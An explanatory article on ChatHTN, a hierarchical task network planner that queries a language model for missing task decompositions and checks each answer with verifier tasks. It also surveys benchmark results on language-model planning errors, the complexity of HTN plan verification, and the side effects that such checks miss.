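# Checking task decompositions proposed by language models, and how repeated queries add up to failure

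## How a planner splits a task, and what it asks of the language model

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) describes hierarchical task network (HTN) planning as a variation of classical planning in which an algorithm uses a library of methods to break down higher-level tasks until only executable actions remain. People have used HTN planning for military planning, for computer-controlled opponents in games and for steering drones.

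The library is the weak point because somebody has to write down how to split every kind of task in every situation where a split is possible. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, call this requirement a major obstacle to wider use. A large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, can usually suggest a plausible split for a task that nobody has written a method for. The planner in *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) uses its own library where it can and queries ChatGPT when the library has no method that applies.

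Some of the suggestions will be wrong. The practical problems are catching a wrong suggestion before anyone acts on it and knowing how the risk grows when one plan needs many suggestions.

### One package, two trucks and a plane

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain their planner with a delivery problem, a standard test case in the field. A package, `pck`, must get from location `src` in one city to `dest` in another. Trucks drive only within a city, and planes fly only between airports. Suppose `truck1` is at `src`, `plane1` is at the first city's airport, `ap1`, and `truck2` is at the second city's airport, `ap2`.

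A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as at(pck, src) and at(truck1, src). An operator formally describes an action by listing its preconditions (what must hold before the action can happen), what the action makes true and what it makes false. For example, loading a package into a truck requires both to be at the same place; afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer at that place. An action *a* is a function on states. If its preconditions hold in state *s*, then *a*(*s*) is the next state; otherwise *a*(*s*) = ∅ and the action is inapplicable.

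A primitive task is a step that one action carries out directly. A compound task, such as moving a package across the country, has to be split into smaller tasks before anything can happen. Some of the tasks in the delivery domain, with their main conditions:

| Task | Kind | Must hold before | Holds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| transportPackage(p, s, d) | compound | p is at s | p is at d |
| truckTransport(p, s, d) | compound | p is at s; s and d are in the same city | p is at d |
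| planeTransport(p, s, d) | compound | p is at s; s and d are airports | p is at d |
| loadTruck(t, p, l) | primitive | t and p are both at l | p is in t |
| drive(t, s, d) | primitive | t is at s; s and d are in the same city | t is at d |

The right-hand column is unusual for the compound tasks. In the standard definition of HTN planning, a compound task has no preconditions or effects of its own, so the planner has nothing to compare the outcome with once the subtasks are done. ChatHTN adds both to tell the language model what a task is for. The planner can also test an answer against the stated effects.

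A method is a stored rule for when and how a planner may decompose a kind of compound task. For instance, the method truckTransportM applies to truckTransport(p, s, d) when some truck *t* is at *s*, and splits the task into loading the truck, driving it and unloading it. The resulting ordered list of smaller tasks is a decomposition.

The planner keeps track of the current state, a list of pending tasks and the plan so far. It always takes the first pending task. If that task is primitive and its action is applicable, the planner computes the next state and adds the action to the plan. If the action is inapplicable, the planner backs up and tries another method. If the task is compound, the planner looks for a method whose preconditions hold and puts that method's subtasks at the front of the list. The plan is finished when the list is empty.

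For the package, the list starts with the single entry transportPackage(pck, src, dest). A method splits it into truckTransport(pck, src, ap1), planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2) and truckTransport(pck, ap2, dest). The planner decomposes the first truck leg with truckTransportM and applies the three resulting actions to its internal copy of the state (no real truck moves yet). Now at(pck, ap1) holds in that copy, and planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2) is first on the list.

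The planner stops here because the library contains no method for planeTransport. An ordinary HTN planner would report that no plan exists, even though the package and an idle plane are at the same airport.

### What goes into the query

ChatHTN instead sends the model a query containing the task to split, its preconditions and intended effects, the current state, and all the available operators, written as short Python functions. The query also includes the helper functions that some preconditions depend on, such as the one that decides whether two places are in the same city. ChatHTN instructs the model to give a complete and logically valid breakdown into ordered steps, using the actual objects in the current state and without inventing new operators.

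The model replies in prose. The planner sends a second query containing that reply and the same background, with an instruction to restate the steps as operator names with arguments, one per line, without explanation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues split the request in two because they got better results from small queries than from one containing every requirement.

For the plane leg, a correct answer would be loadPlane(plane1, pck, ap1), fly(plane1, ap1, ap2), unloadPlane(plane1, pck, ap2). The planner puts these primitive tasks at the front of its list, followed by a verifier task that can be applied only if the package is at ap2, and then continues as before. It has a method for the last truck leg, so it does not need to query the language model again.

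The planner gives the model one task and one state, but not the tasks further down the list or the hierarchy built so far. The model has to answer entirely in primitive tasks, so it can't return part of the problem to the planner as a smaller compound task. The designers say they plan to lift that restriction.

### Two ways an answer can be wrong

Suppose the only plane is at ap2 when the query goes out. The three steps above are now wrong because they include an inapplicable action. A package at ap1 can't be loaded into a plane at ap2, so a correct answer must first fly the plane to ap1.

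If the plane is back at ap1 and the model answers with only loadPlane followed by fly, both actions are applicable, but they do not produce the task's effects. The package ends up inside the plane at ap2, not at ap2 itself, so truck2 has nothing to pick up.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines these two failures exactly. Let the starting state be *s*₀ and the plan be *a*₁, …, *a*_T, with each action *a*_t turning *s*_{t−1} into *s*_t. The plan is executable if every *a*_t is applicable in *s*_{t−1}. It is valid if it is executable and the final state *s*_T satisfies the goal. For a single decomposition, the goal is the set of intended effects of the task the model was asked to split.

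They also counted how often each failure occurs. They gave four models 50 planning tasks in plain language, ten of them in a delivery domain much like the one above, and checked every plan against a hidden formal model. Depending on the style of prompt, 46 to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, and these made up 89% of all failed plans. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were 2.5 to 9% of the total. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, which are old by now and don't reason at length before answering, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current systems. The split between the two kinds of failure is more useful, though it varies too. For the smallest Gemini model under the plainest prompt, 45% of plans were executable and only 25% reached the goal, so about a quarter of its failures were plans that ran but missed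 the goal.

The balance may also shift as models improve. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model from educational testing to several open models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. Two separate abilities explained the results best. The first, judging whether an action applies and what state it leads to, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out which facts and goals are reachable at all, hardly changed. If that pattern holds for larger systems (the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small), inapplicable actions should decline faster than mistakes about where a sequence of actions can lead.

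A planner can also send a query about a task that can't be done. For example, if there is no plane anywhere, no sequence of available actions moves the package to ap2. A good reply would be that the task is impossible, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that their systems recognised unsolvable tasks in only 8.9% of episodes and nearly always produced some plan. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made their problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still returned a sequence of steps.

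### Sound and complete

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. Both properties are relative to the formal model. If the operators wrongly allow trucks to drive across the sea, a sound planner may return a plan that relies on this. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returns a plan is sound.

A language model by itself is neither sound nor complete. If a separate program tests each plan the language model proposes and discards those that fail, the combined system is sound, because the remaining plans are correct relative to the formal model. The check doesn't make the system complete, because the language model may never propose a correct plan.

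Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound, in a proof that relies on the verifier tasks, but they say it isn't complete. Some of the incompleteness comes from SHOP, the older HTN planner whose procedure ChatHTN follows. SHOP can choose a method that leads into an endless loop when another method would have led to a plan. ChatHTN stops such a loop when it reaches the same task in the same state again, and returns no plan.

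ChatGPT rarely gives the same output twice for the same input, and ChatHTN sometimes failed on a problem and later solved it, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Its designers therefore allowed five runs per test. With every truckTransport method removed from the delivery domain, for example, the first run failed after five queries and the second found a plan after two. In a sound planner, then, a wrong answer from the model can delay the plan or prevent the planner from finding one, but it can't produce a plan that puts the package on the wrong plane.

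### How often proposed plans are wrong

Much of the early work assumed that language models are very bad at planning without help. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) described progress on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, as surprisingly slow despite many new models, but that assessment is now out of date.

The clearest evidence is a test by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each model received the formal description of the problem and had one attempt to write a full plan, without tools. A program called VAL then replayed every plan step by step and rejected any that included an action that wasn't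 possible at that point or missed the goal. The classical planners in the comparison, which search for plans without a language model, had 30 minutes per problem.

To see how far the models leaned on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues also ran a version in which random strings replaced every action, object and predicate name. Out of 360 problems, each solver got this many right:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
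|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model beat a competition winner on problems with ordinary names and nearly matched it when the names were random strings. Recognition may explain some of the second result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems with random strings than with ordinary names, so recognition can't be the main explanation.

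Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, almost a third, and its failure rate varied widely by domain. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, and 44 in a sandwich-making domain, but only 16 in a domain of planetary rovers and 15 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It solved 30 in Transport, the domain closest to the package example.

Many of these problems are very large. Some had up to 477 blocks to stack, and some required plans of more than 1,000 steps. Plan length doesn't fully explain the failures, since GPT-5 produced one valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 20 of the 45 floor-painting problems, for which the longest plan that a standard classical planner found had 62 steps. Still, a failure rate measured on problems this large probably greatly overestimates the failure rate for a query about one plane leg.

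Models still differ widely on smaller problems. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave two models PlanBench's delivery problems in plain language, without a planner. Gemini-3-flash succeeded on 96.8% and GPT-5.4 on 49.3%. When the names were disguised, Gemini-3-flash scored 97.5% and GPT-5.4 dropped to 7.3%. Another language model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. It could mark down a correct plan that took a different route, so these figures are less reliable than VAL's, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

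Newer models still make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. In *Seeing Is Not Planning* (November 2026), Li, Lin and colleagues tested nine models on railway puzzles in which the model adds pieces of track to a board and a simulator then runs all the cars at once. On 1,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol's first layout worked 66.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 59.6%. On a separate set of 200 hard puzzles, the figures were 30.5% and 19.5%.

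A smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, correctly predicted how a given layout would run in 91.3% of cases on a panel of 180 puzzles, but only 22.8% of its own first layouts for the same puzzles worked, so knowing the rules was not the main problem. This setting is harder than ChatHTN's, because the model reads the board from an image and has to coordinate several moving cars. But the result shows that a model can get the effects of each step right and still put together a sequence that fails.

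### Agents that plan with software tools

Most language-model planning now happens in agents, programs in which the model calls software tools such as search engines or calendars. The operators in these programs have no formal description. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 agent planning cases across 22 fields. In some cases the model had to write the entire plan in advance. In others it was given the first part of a run, including what the tools had returned, and had to write the next one to three steps.

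GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next-step cases right. The figures were 64.1% and 77.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19.5% and 57.6% for the older GPT-4o. All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on next-step cases. Within the next-step cases, every model became less accurate as the number of steps to predict rose from one to three.

Sun and colleagues sort errors into six categories, and a single plan can have several:

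- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping early or leaving out part of the task
- violating a stated constraint
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite or steps in the wrong order
- misusing a tool
- making up facts or results

Faulty logic roughly corresponds to an inapplicable action in a formal planner, and leaving out part of the task corresponds to effects that do not result. The other errors fit these planning terms less well. Violated constraints were the most common error in GPT-5's whole plans, at 16.4% of cases against 6.3% for faulty logic, but a formal planner could detect them only if somebody had written the constraint into the operators or the goal. In the next-step cases, faulty logic was more common, at 16.3% against 5.9% for violated constraints. As with La Malfa's results, the judge was a language model, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong.

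In one of their experiments, adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next-step cases. ChatHTN lists every operator in the domain each time it queries the model. This hardly matters with the handful of operators in the delivery domain, but in a domain with hundreds, it might help to send only the relevant ones.

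A plan can remain invalid even after the language model tries to repair it. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tested a planner for tool-using agents. After one repair attempt, the plan was still invalid in 23% of planning turns when gpt-oss-20b wrote it, 19% when Qwen3-32B did, and 4% when GPT-5 mini did.

None of these numbers is the error rate for a planeTransport query. ChatHTN's tests used gpt-4-turbo, a far weaker model than the leading ones of 2026, and a current model asked for three or four steps in a familiar domain is probably right nearly every time. But the error rate per query depends on the model, the domain and the length of the answer, and nothing here suggests that it reaches zero. Anyone running such a planner would need to measure the rate on their own tasks. They would also need to count the queries, because a planner with no plane method sends a new one for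 every package that travels by plane, and each query is another chance for the plan to fail.

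## Checking a proposed decomposition by simulating it

ChatHTN tests the language model's answer by applying the proposed steps, one at a time, to its internal copy of the state. This catches an inapplicable action immediately, because the planner can't compute a next state. A sequence that runs to the end but leaves a package in the wrong place is harder to catch, because the check requires a description of what the task should achieve, which ordinary HTN planning doesn't include.

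### Why an ordinary HTN planner has nothing to compare with

In classical planning the goal is a list of facts, so anyone can tell whether a plan worked by looking at the final state. In standard HTN planning, a compound task is just a name whose meaning comes entirely from its methods. *From Task Definitions and Plan Traces to HTN Methods* (Hogg, 2007) explains that a plan is therefore correct if some hierarchy of decompositions leads from the top-level task to the plan's actions, and that the only way to check the plan is to find such a hierarchy.

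By the standard definition, truckTransport means whatever its methods do. If truckTransportM were mistakenly written without the unloading step, a plan that leaves the package in the truck would still be a correct way to carry out truckTransport. The problem is much worse with a language model, because its answer serves as a method for one occasion. Any sequence that runs would then count as a correct decomposition of planeTransport, even one that flies the plane to ap2 without the package.

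Hogg needed a better definition for a different purpose, building a program that learns methods from example plans. Such a program has to recognise which stretch of a plan accomplished which task, and it can't tell this from the tasks' names. Hogg drew on process models, which give each task preconditions and effects. If the preconditions hold at the start and the actions accomplish the task, the effects must hold at the end. A program can then check a plan by testing the first task's preconditions in the starting state, applying that task's actions, testing its effects in the resulting state, and continuing from there with the next task.

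*HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) presents a learning algorithm that uses these annotated tasks. The algorithm takes solved planning problems, finds the parts of each plan that accomplish an annotated task, and turns those parts into methods. An annotation is much easier to write than a method because it can omit how the package gets to its destination.

Many other hierarchical formalisms allow such annotations. In *More than a Name*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe how the annotations can help a modeller check that a method's plans do what the task is meant to do. The modeller runs that kind of test while writing the library, but ChatHTN has to test during planning because the model's decomposition doesn't exist until the reply arrives.

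It does so with verifier tasks. The verifier task for a compound task *t*₀ is a primitive task whose preconditions are the effects of *t*₀ and whose action changes nothing. If *E* is the set of those effects, the verifier action *v* gives *v*(*s*) = *s* when everything in *E* holds in state *s*, and *v*(*s*) = ∅ otherwise. The planner already tests the preconditions of every primitive task, so verifier tasks need no extra machinery.

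### The algorithm

ChatHTN handles primitive tasks as any HTN planner does. When the first task on the pending list (*t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) is compound and the current state is *s*, it works like this:

1. Try the methods in the library one after another. For each applicable method, put its subtasks and then the verifier task for *t*₀ in front of (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), and continue from *s*. Return the first complete plan that results.
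2. If no method has led to a complete plan, query the model about *t*₀. Use the second prompt to turn its reply into a list of primitive tasks, put these and the verifier task for *t*₀ in front of (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), and continue from *s*. Return the complete plan if there is one, and failure otherwise.

(In the published pseudocode, the planner returns an empty plan once the list is empty, instead of the plan it has built, which must be a slip.)

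The planner queries the model only as a last resort, when no method applies or every applicable method has led to a dead end later on. One wrong answer can therefore set off several more queries. Suppose the model gets the plane leg wrong. The planner goes back to its previous choice, how to decompose the first truck leg, and tries any other truckTransport methods. If none of them leads to a plan, it queries the model about that truck leg, although nothing was wrong with the original decomposition. It then returns to transportPackage and may query the model about the entire delivery.

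The planner also gives the model no feedback on what went wrong. It sends one query each time it reaches the last step, and if the answer fails, it backtracks. It doesn't check a compound task's preconditions before sending a query about it, because they are only used in the prompt. If the package weren't at ap1, the planner would still send a query about flying it from there.

### Three answers for the plane leg

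When the planner reaches planeTransport(pck, ap1, ap2), the package, `truck1` and `plane1` are all at ap1. Let `truck2` and a second plane, `plane2`, be at ap2. Here is what happens to three possible answers:

| Complete answer | Answer with the wrong plane | Answer without unloading |
|---|---|---|
| loadPlane(plane1, pck, ap1): the package is now in plane1 | loadPlane(plane2, pck, ap1): inapplicable, because plane2 is at ap2 | loadPlane(plane1, pck, ap1): the package is now in plane1 |
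| fly(plane1, ap1, ap2): plane1 is now at ap2 | | fly(plane1, ap1, ap2): plane1 is now at ap2 |
| unloadPlane(plane1, pck, ap2): the package is now at ap2 | | verifier task: inapplicable, because the package is in plane1 |
| verifier task: applicable, nothing changes | | |

After the complete answer, the planner moves on to the last truck leg, and `truck2` is waiting in the right place.

Any HTN planner would detect the wrong plane without annotations. ChatHTN discards the whole answer at this point, although replacing `plane2` with `plane1` throughout would repair it.

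The answer without unloading passes every precondition test, so only the verifier task stops it. Without a verifier task, the outcome would depend on the remaining tasks. In this delivery the next task is the truck leg from ap2, and truckTransportM doesn't apply because the package isn't at ap2 yet. The planner would query the model about the truck leg, and a good reply would start by unloading the plane, so the delivery might still succeed. In that case the verifier task has rejected an answer that a later step could have corrected. But if the package only had to get to ap2, the plane leg would be the last task, and a planner without verifier tasks would report success after the flight with the package still on board.

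### Why every returned plan is correct

The soundness proof needs a definition of when a plan satisfies a list of compound tasks. A plan (*a*₀, …, *a*ₘ) satisfies a single task *t*₀ if every action is applicable in turn and the effects of *t*₀ hold in the final state. It satisfies a longer list (*t*₀, …, *t*ₙ) if some first part of the plan satisfies *t*₀ and the rest, starting from the state in which that part ends, satisfies (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ).

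ChatHTN's plans meet this definition. The planner adds an action only after computing the next state, so the plan is executable. It also puts a verifier task after the subtasks of every compound task, whether a method or the model supplied the subtasks. The planner can't skip the verifier task and can complete it only if the compound task's effects hold at that point. The verifier task doesn't change the state, so the next task starts from the state that passed the test. The planner returns a plan only when the task list is empty, and by then it has completed every verifier task.

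The proof doesn't depend on where the steps came from. ChatHTN would still be sound if random sequences of actions replaced ChatGPT's answers, though it would hardly ever return a plan. The proof assumes that the operators and annotations are correct, and it covers a task's effects only at the moment the task ends.

### Why hand-written methods need the check too

ChatHTN also adds verifier tasks after handwritten methods. These tasks would be unnecessary in a library without gaps. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call their methods well-crafted, meaning that plans are correct even without verifier tasks as long as the planner never queries ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT supplied some of the decompositions, plans could go wrong even when most still came from these methods.

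They had seen something similar in their work on learning methods from example plans. Methods learned from a single example always produced correct plans when the planner reused them, but methods learned from several examples interacted in unexpected ways, and some of the resulting plans didn't achieve the task.

Suppose, for example, that a cleaning robot has a hand-written method for cleaning a house, which sweeps the kitchen and then the hall. The method is correct as long as every way of sweeping a room puts the dust in a bin. The library has no method for sweeping the hall, so the model proposes sweeping the hall's dust into the kitchen. Both verifier tasks pass, because each room is clean when the robot finishes sweeping it. But the kitchen is now dirty again, and only a verifier task at the end of the hand-written method can detect this. In ChatHTN's household domain, the planner checks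 whether a house is clean by testing whether every room is clean, which is the test this case requires.

### Loops and missed plans

ChatGPT's answers sometimes sent ChatHTN into an endless loop. The cleaning example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the method for cleaning a house is to sweep a dirty room and then clean the house again, until no room is dirty. If the model's way of sweeping always moves the dust into the next room, the robot cleans the kitchen and dirties the hall, then cleans the hall and dirties the kitchen. Each sweep passes its own verifier task, but the planner never reaches the verifier task for the whole house because it keeps adding new tasks ahead of it.

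ChatHTN stops this by backtracking whenever it reaches the same task in the same state twice. Here, it backtracks the second time it reaches the task of cleaning the house while only the kitchen is dirty.

The rule ignores the rest of the task list, so if a list contains the same task twice and nothing changes in between, the planner will treat the repetition as a loop and may give up on a good plan. The rule as described also gives the model only one chance per run at a given task in a given state, even if the planner returns there by another route.

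This adds to the gaps that ChatHTN inherits from SHOP, because one wrong answer can make a run fail when a second answer would have let it succeed.

### What the tests found

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN in three domains: package delivery, a household robot that cleans and organises rooms, and a drone that scans a disaster area and moves survivors to safety. For each domain, they made one problem that involves every compound task. They then removed each method from the library in turn, followed by all the methods for each task in turn.

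The paper also describes a test with no methods. This is equivalent to removing only the top-level task's methods, because the model answers in primitive tasks and the planner never uses the other methods. Each case was run up to five times with GPT-4-turbo, stopping at the first success.

With the full library, ChatHTN solved all three problems without a query. With something removed, it solved all 39 cases within five runs (one row appears twice in the published results, and this count includes it once). Eight of the 39 needed no query, because the missing method covered only a special situation, such as a task that is already done. Of the other 31, the first run succeeded in 26, always with one or two queries. These are the five that needed more runs:

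| Removed from the library | Runs | Queries in each run |
|---|---|---|
| All truckTransport methods | 2 | 5, 2 |
| One truckTransport method | 2 | 5, 2 |
| All transportPackage methods | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One transportPackage method | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| All methods for the top-level search-and-rescue task | 2 | 1, 1 |

With no truckTransport methods, two queries is the least a successful run can need, because the delivery has two truck legs and ChatHTN doesn't keep the first answer. (The extension in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* does keep it, as a method.)

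In both transportPackage cases, ChatGPT had to plan the whole delivery in primitive steps, and only two of its nine attempts worked. The planeTransport cases went much better. Of the three where a gap in planeTransport did or could have required a query, one needed no query and two succeeded with a single query each. The case with no planeTransport methods also succeeded with a single query. These results fit the idea that short requests are easier than long ones, but there are far too few cases to estimate how much easier. One of the transportPackage cases succeeded only on the fifth and last run, and would have counted as a failure if that run had failed too.

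For the unsolvable problems, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues removed a condition that the solution depended on and left the library complete. ChatHTN returned no plan in any domain. It still sent four queries in the delivery domain, three in the household domain and four in search and rescue, because it queries ChatGPT whenever all the methods fail. It rejected every sequence that ChatGPT proposed.

Without the proof, three unsolvable problems would be weak evidence of soundness. They mainly help to show that the code follows the algorithm. Running a separate validator such as VAL on all the returned plans would have tested this better, but the published results don't include such a check.

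The tests also use only one problem per domain, and ChatGPT had probably seen similar domains in training. Tuning and testing together cost about $30 per domain, and GPT-4-turbo was a budget choice even at the time. A better model should find plans more often, but the plans it returned would be no more correct relative to the formal model.

### HTN plan verification

Planning researchers, by contrast, usually use "HTN plan verification" to mean checking a finished sequence of actions against a library of methods. They check whether the sequence is executable and whether the permitted decompositions could have produced it.

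The two checks can give different results. An HTN verifier would reject ChatHTN's correct delivery plan, because the library has no method for planeTransport and so could not have produced the three plane actions. If the library contained the faulty truckTransportM, which lacks an unloading step, the verifier would accept a plan that leaves the package in the truck. ChatHTN's check would accept the first plan and reject the second.

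HTN plan verification is also much harder than checking a classical plan, which can be replayed quickly even when it is long. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that the hierarchical version is NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm a hierarchy it is given, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even if the sequence is known to be executable, and even if the actions have no preconditions or effects.

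The difficulty comes from interleaving. If a truck carries several packages at once, the actions for different deliveries mix, and the verifier has to determine which action belongs to which task. When every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, as in ChatHTN, the actions for each task stay together in a block. Verification then resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar, which a program can do in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). ChatHTN doesn't have to solve even this easier problem, because it builds the hierarchy while it plans, and the hierarchy shows which actions belong to which task.

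These results assume that all variables have already been replaced with actual objects, so that loadTruck(t, p, l) becomes a separate action for every combination of truck, package and place. On large problems this step can itself become a bottleneck. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) shows how hard the problem is when the variables stay in place. If every method has at least one subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. If a method may have no subtasks (for instance, because the package is already at its destination), it is EXPTIME-complete, and the worst cases need exponential time. Both results hold even when the subtasks have a fixed order.

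### Correcting a plan or the library

An HTN verifier that rejects a plan usually gives no reason. In *Correcting Hierarchical Plans by Action Deletion*, Barták, Ondrčková and colleagues look for the fewest actions that can be deleted to leave a valid plan. The deleted actions show the user what was wrong.

They argue that the first failed precondition can be misleading. Suppose a delivery plan contains a flight by a plane that isn't at the departure airport. Bringing the plane there first would satisfy the precondition, but if the flight belongs to no task, the right correction is to delete it. Finding the smallest set of deletions is also NP-complete.

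Deleting actions can't fix the answer that never unloads the plane, because that answer is missing an action. Barták and colleagues left out insertion because choosing actions to add is a form of planning, and no algorithm can solve the resulting problem in every case. *What to Do if a Plan Does Not Comply* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) presents the first system that can both delete and insert actions, for plans whose subtasks have a fixed order. When the new system is limited to deletion, it is also faster than the earlier one. In an invited talk at a 2025 workshop of the planning conference ICAPS, Barták argued that the same technique could be used for plan recognition, plan repair and planning itself.

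None of these systems would fix the plane leg, because they correct a plan to fit the library, and the gap is in the library. Lutalo and Bercher repair the library instead in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*. They start from a plan that ought to be valid and a library whose methods lack some actions. Their program first removes the parts of the library that can't contribute to the plan. A language model then proposes actions to insert into the remaining methods, and a parser tests whether the repaired library can produce the plan.

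This technique solved nearly three times as many test problems as the only earlier one, even though Lutalo and Bercher had replaced all the names with numbers and codes. The parser confirms that the repaired methods can produce this one plan. They may still differ from the methods the library's author intended, and the difference would appear only in other plans.

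## What a passed check does not guarantee

ChatHTN's soundness proof guarantees that every action in a returned plan was applicable in the planner's copy of the state, and that every compound task had its intended effects when it ended. A delivery can still go wrong if the copy differs from the real airport, the plan changes things that no task's effects mention, or a later task undoes an earlier one. A decomposition can also pass its own check but make the remaining tasks impossible.

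### The simulated plane flies and the real one doesn't

Suppose mechanics have grounded `plane1` because of an engine fault, but the operator for flying only requires the plane to be at the departure airport. Loading, flying and unloading are all applicable in the simulation and the verifier task passes, but the real package stays at the departure airport in the grounded plane.

A check can pass wrongly because an operator lacks a condition or because the recorded state is wrong, for instance if `plane1` left an hour ago. Adding a condition doesn't help if nobody records the fact it depends on. Planners usually make a closed-world assumption, which *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) defines as listing all the true facts in the state and treating everything else as false. If the operator required that the plane not be grounded, and nobody had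 recorded that it was, the check would still pass.

Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes except through the plan's own actions, so the check does not account for another dispatcher taking `truck2` in the meantime. Georgievski and Aiello describe the same difficulty with online booking services. Planners assume that all information is available before planning starts, but a service may not respond, or may have only business-class tickets left.

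Georgievski and Aiello recount that the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, the planner whose procedure ChatHTN follows, in 2000 because errors in SHOP's domain knowledge led it to produce plans that didn't solve the problems. More careful modelling would have helped, but it has limits. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model of a complex real setting is bound to be incomplete, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it.

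### Side effects that nobody listed

Now suppose `plane1` works but already holds another customer's package, `pck9`, which should go to a third airport, `ap3`. The model proposes loading `pck`, flying to `ap2` and unloading `pck`. The verifier task tests only whether `pck` is at `ap2`, so the answer passes and `pck9` ends up in the wrong city. The planner's copy of the state includes the location of `pck9`, but nothing tests that location.

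In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define a side effect as any state change that the goal didn't explicitly call for. By this definition, even the ordinary plane leg has three: the package is no longer at ap1, `plane1` is no longer at ap1, and `plane1` is now at ap2. A check that rejected all side effects would therefore reject every delivery.

A planner could instead look for the plan with the fewest side effects. For the plane leg, that plan would fly `plane1` home empty, because this leaves only one change that the goal didn't require. Klassen and colleagues point out that counting side effects doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

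One proposal is to look at what other people or machines can still do after a plan is carried out. Each goal that others might have, and could have reached before the plan, gets a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach, so lower is better. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. The direct route to the factory cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of their possible goals, for a score of 3. A route on which the truck cleans up some of the oil scores 1.

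Flying `pck9` to ap2 would score 0 if another plane could still take it on to ap3, but the flight would ruin a plan that starts by unloading `pck9` at ap1. Klassen and colleagues have a separate score that counts the specific plans that no longer work.

A simpler remedy is to state what must never happen. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, such as "a package other than `pck` has left its city". Their planner also learns to recognise states from which a violation is unavoidable, which often worked better than discarding states only after a violation occurs.

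Somebody has to think of the condition in advance, though, and the state has to contain the relevant facts. If `pck` holds vaccines and the cargo hold is unheated, a planner with no facts about temperature can't detect the damage. Klassen and colleagues note that people usually design planning domains for specific tasks and often leave out the symbols needed to describe side effects.

### Later tasks that undo earlier ones

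The task list can contain several deliveries. Suppose the first is to take `pck` to ap2, where a customer will collect it, and the second is to take another package, `pckB`, from ap2 to ap1. When the planner queries the model about the second delivery, the query shows both packages at ap2 but not which tasks are done, so the model cannot tell that `pck` should stay there.

If the model proposes loading both packages, flying to ap1 and unloading both, the verifier task for the second delivery passes, as the one for the first delivery did earlier. ChatHTN then returns a plan that takes `pck` to ap2 and back again. This plan is correct by the definition in the soundness proof, which doesn't require the result of the first delivery to last.

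In the cleaning robot example, a verifier task for the whole house caught this kind of mistake. The two deliveries have no common parent task, so no such test exists. The planner could add one by testing the effects of all top-level tasks again when the list is empty. If these sets of effects are *E*₀, …, *E*ₙ, the final state would have to satisfy *E*₀ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ.

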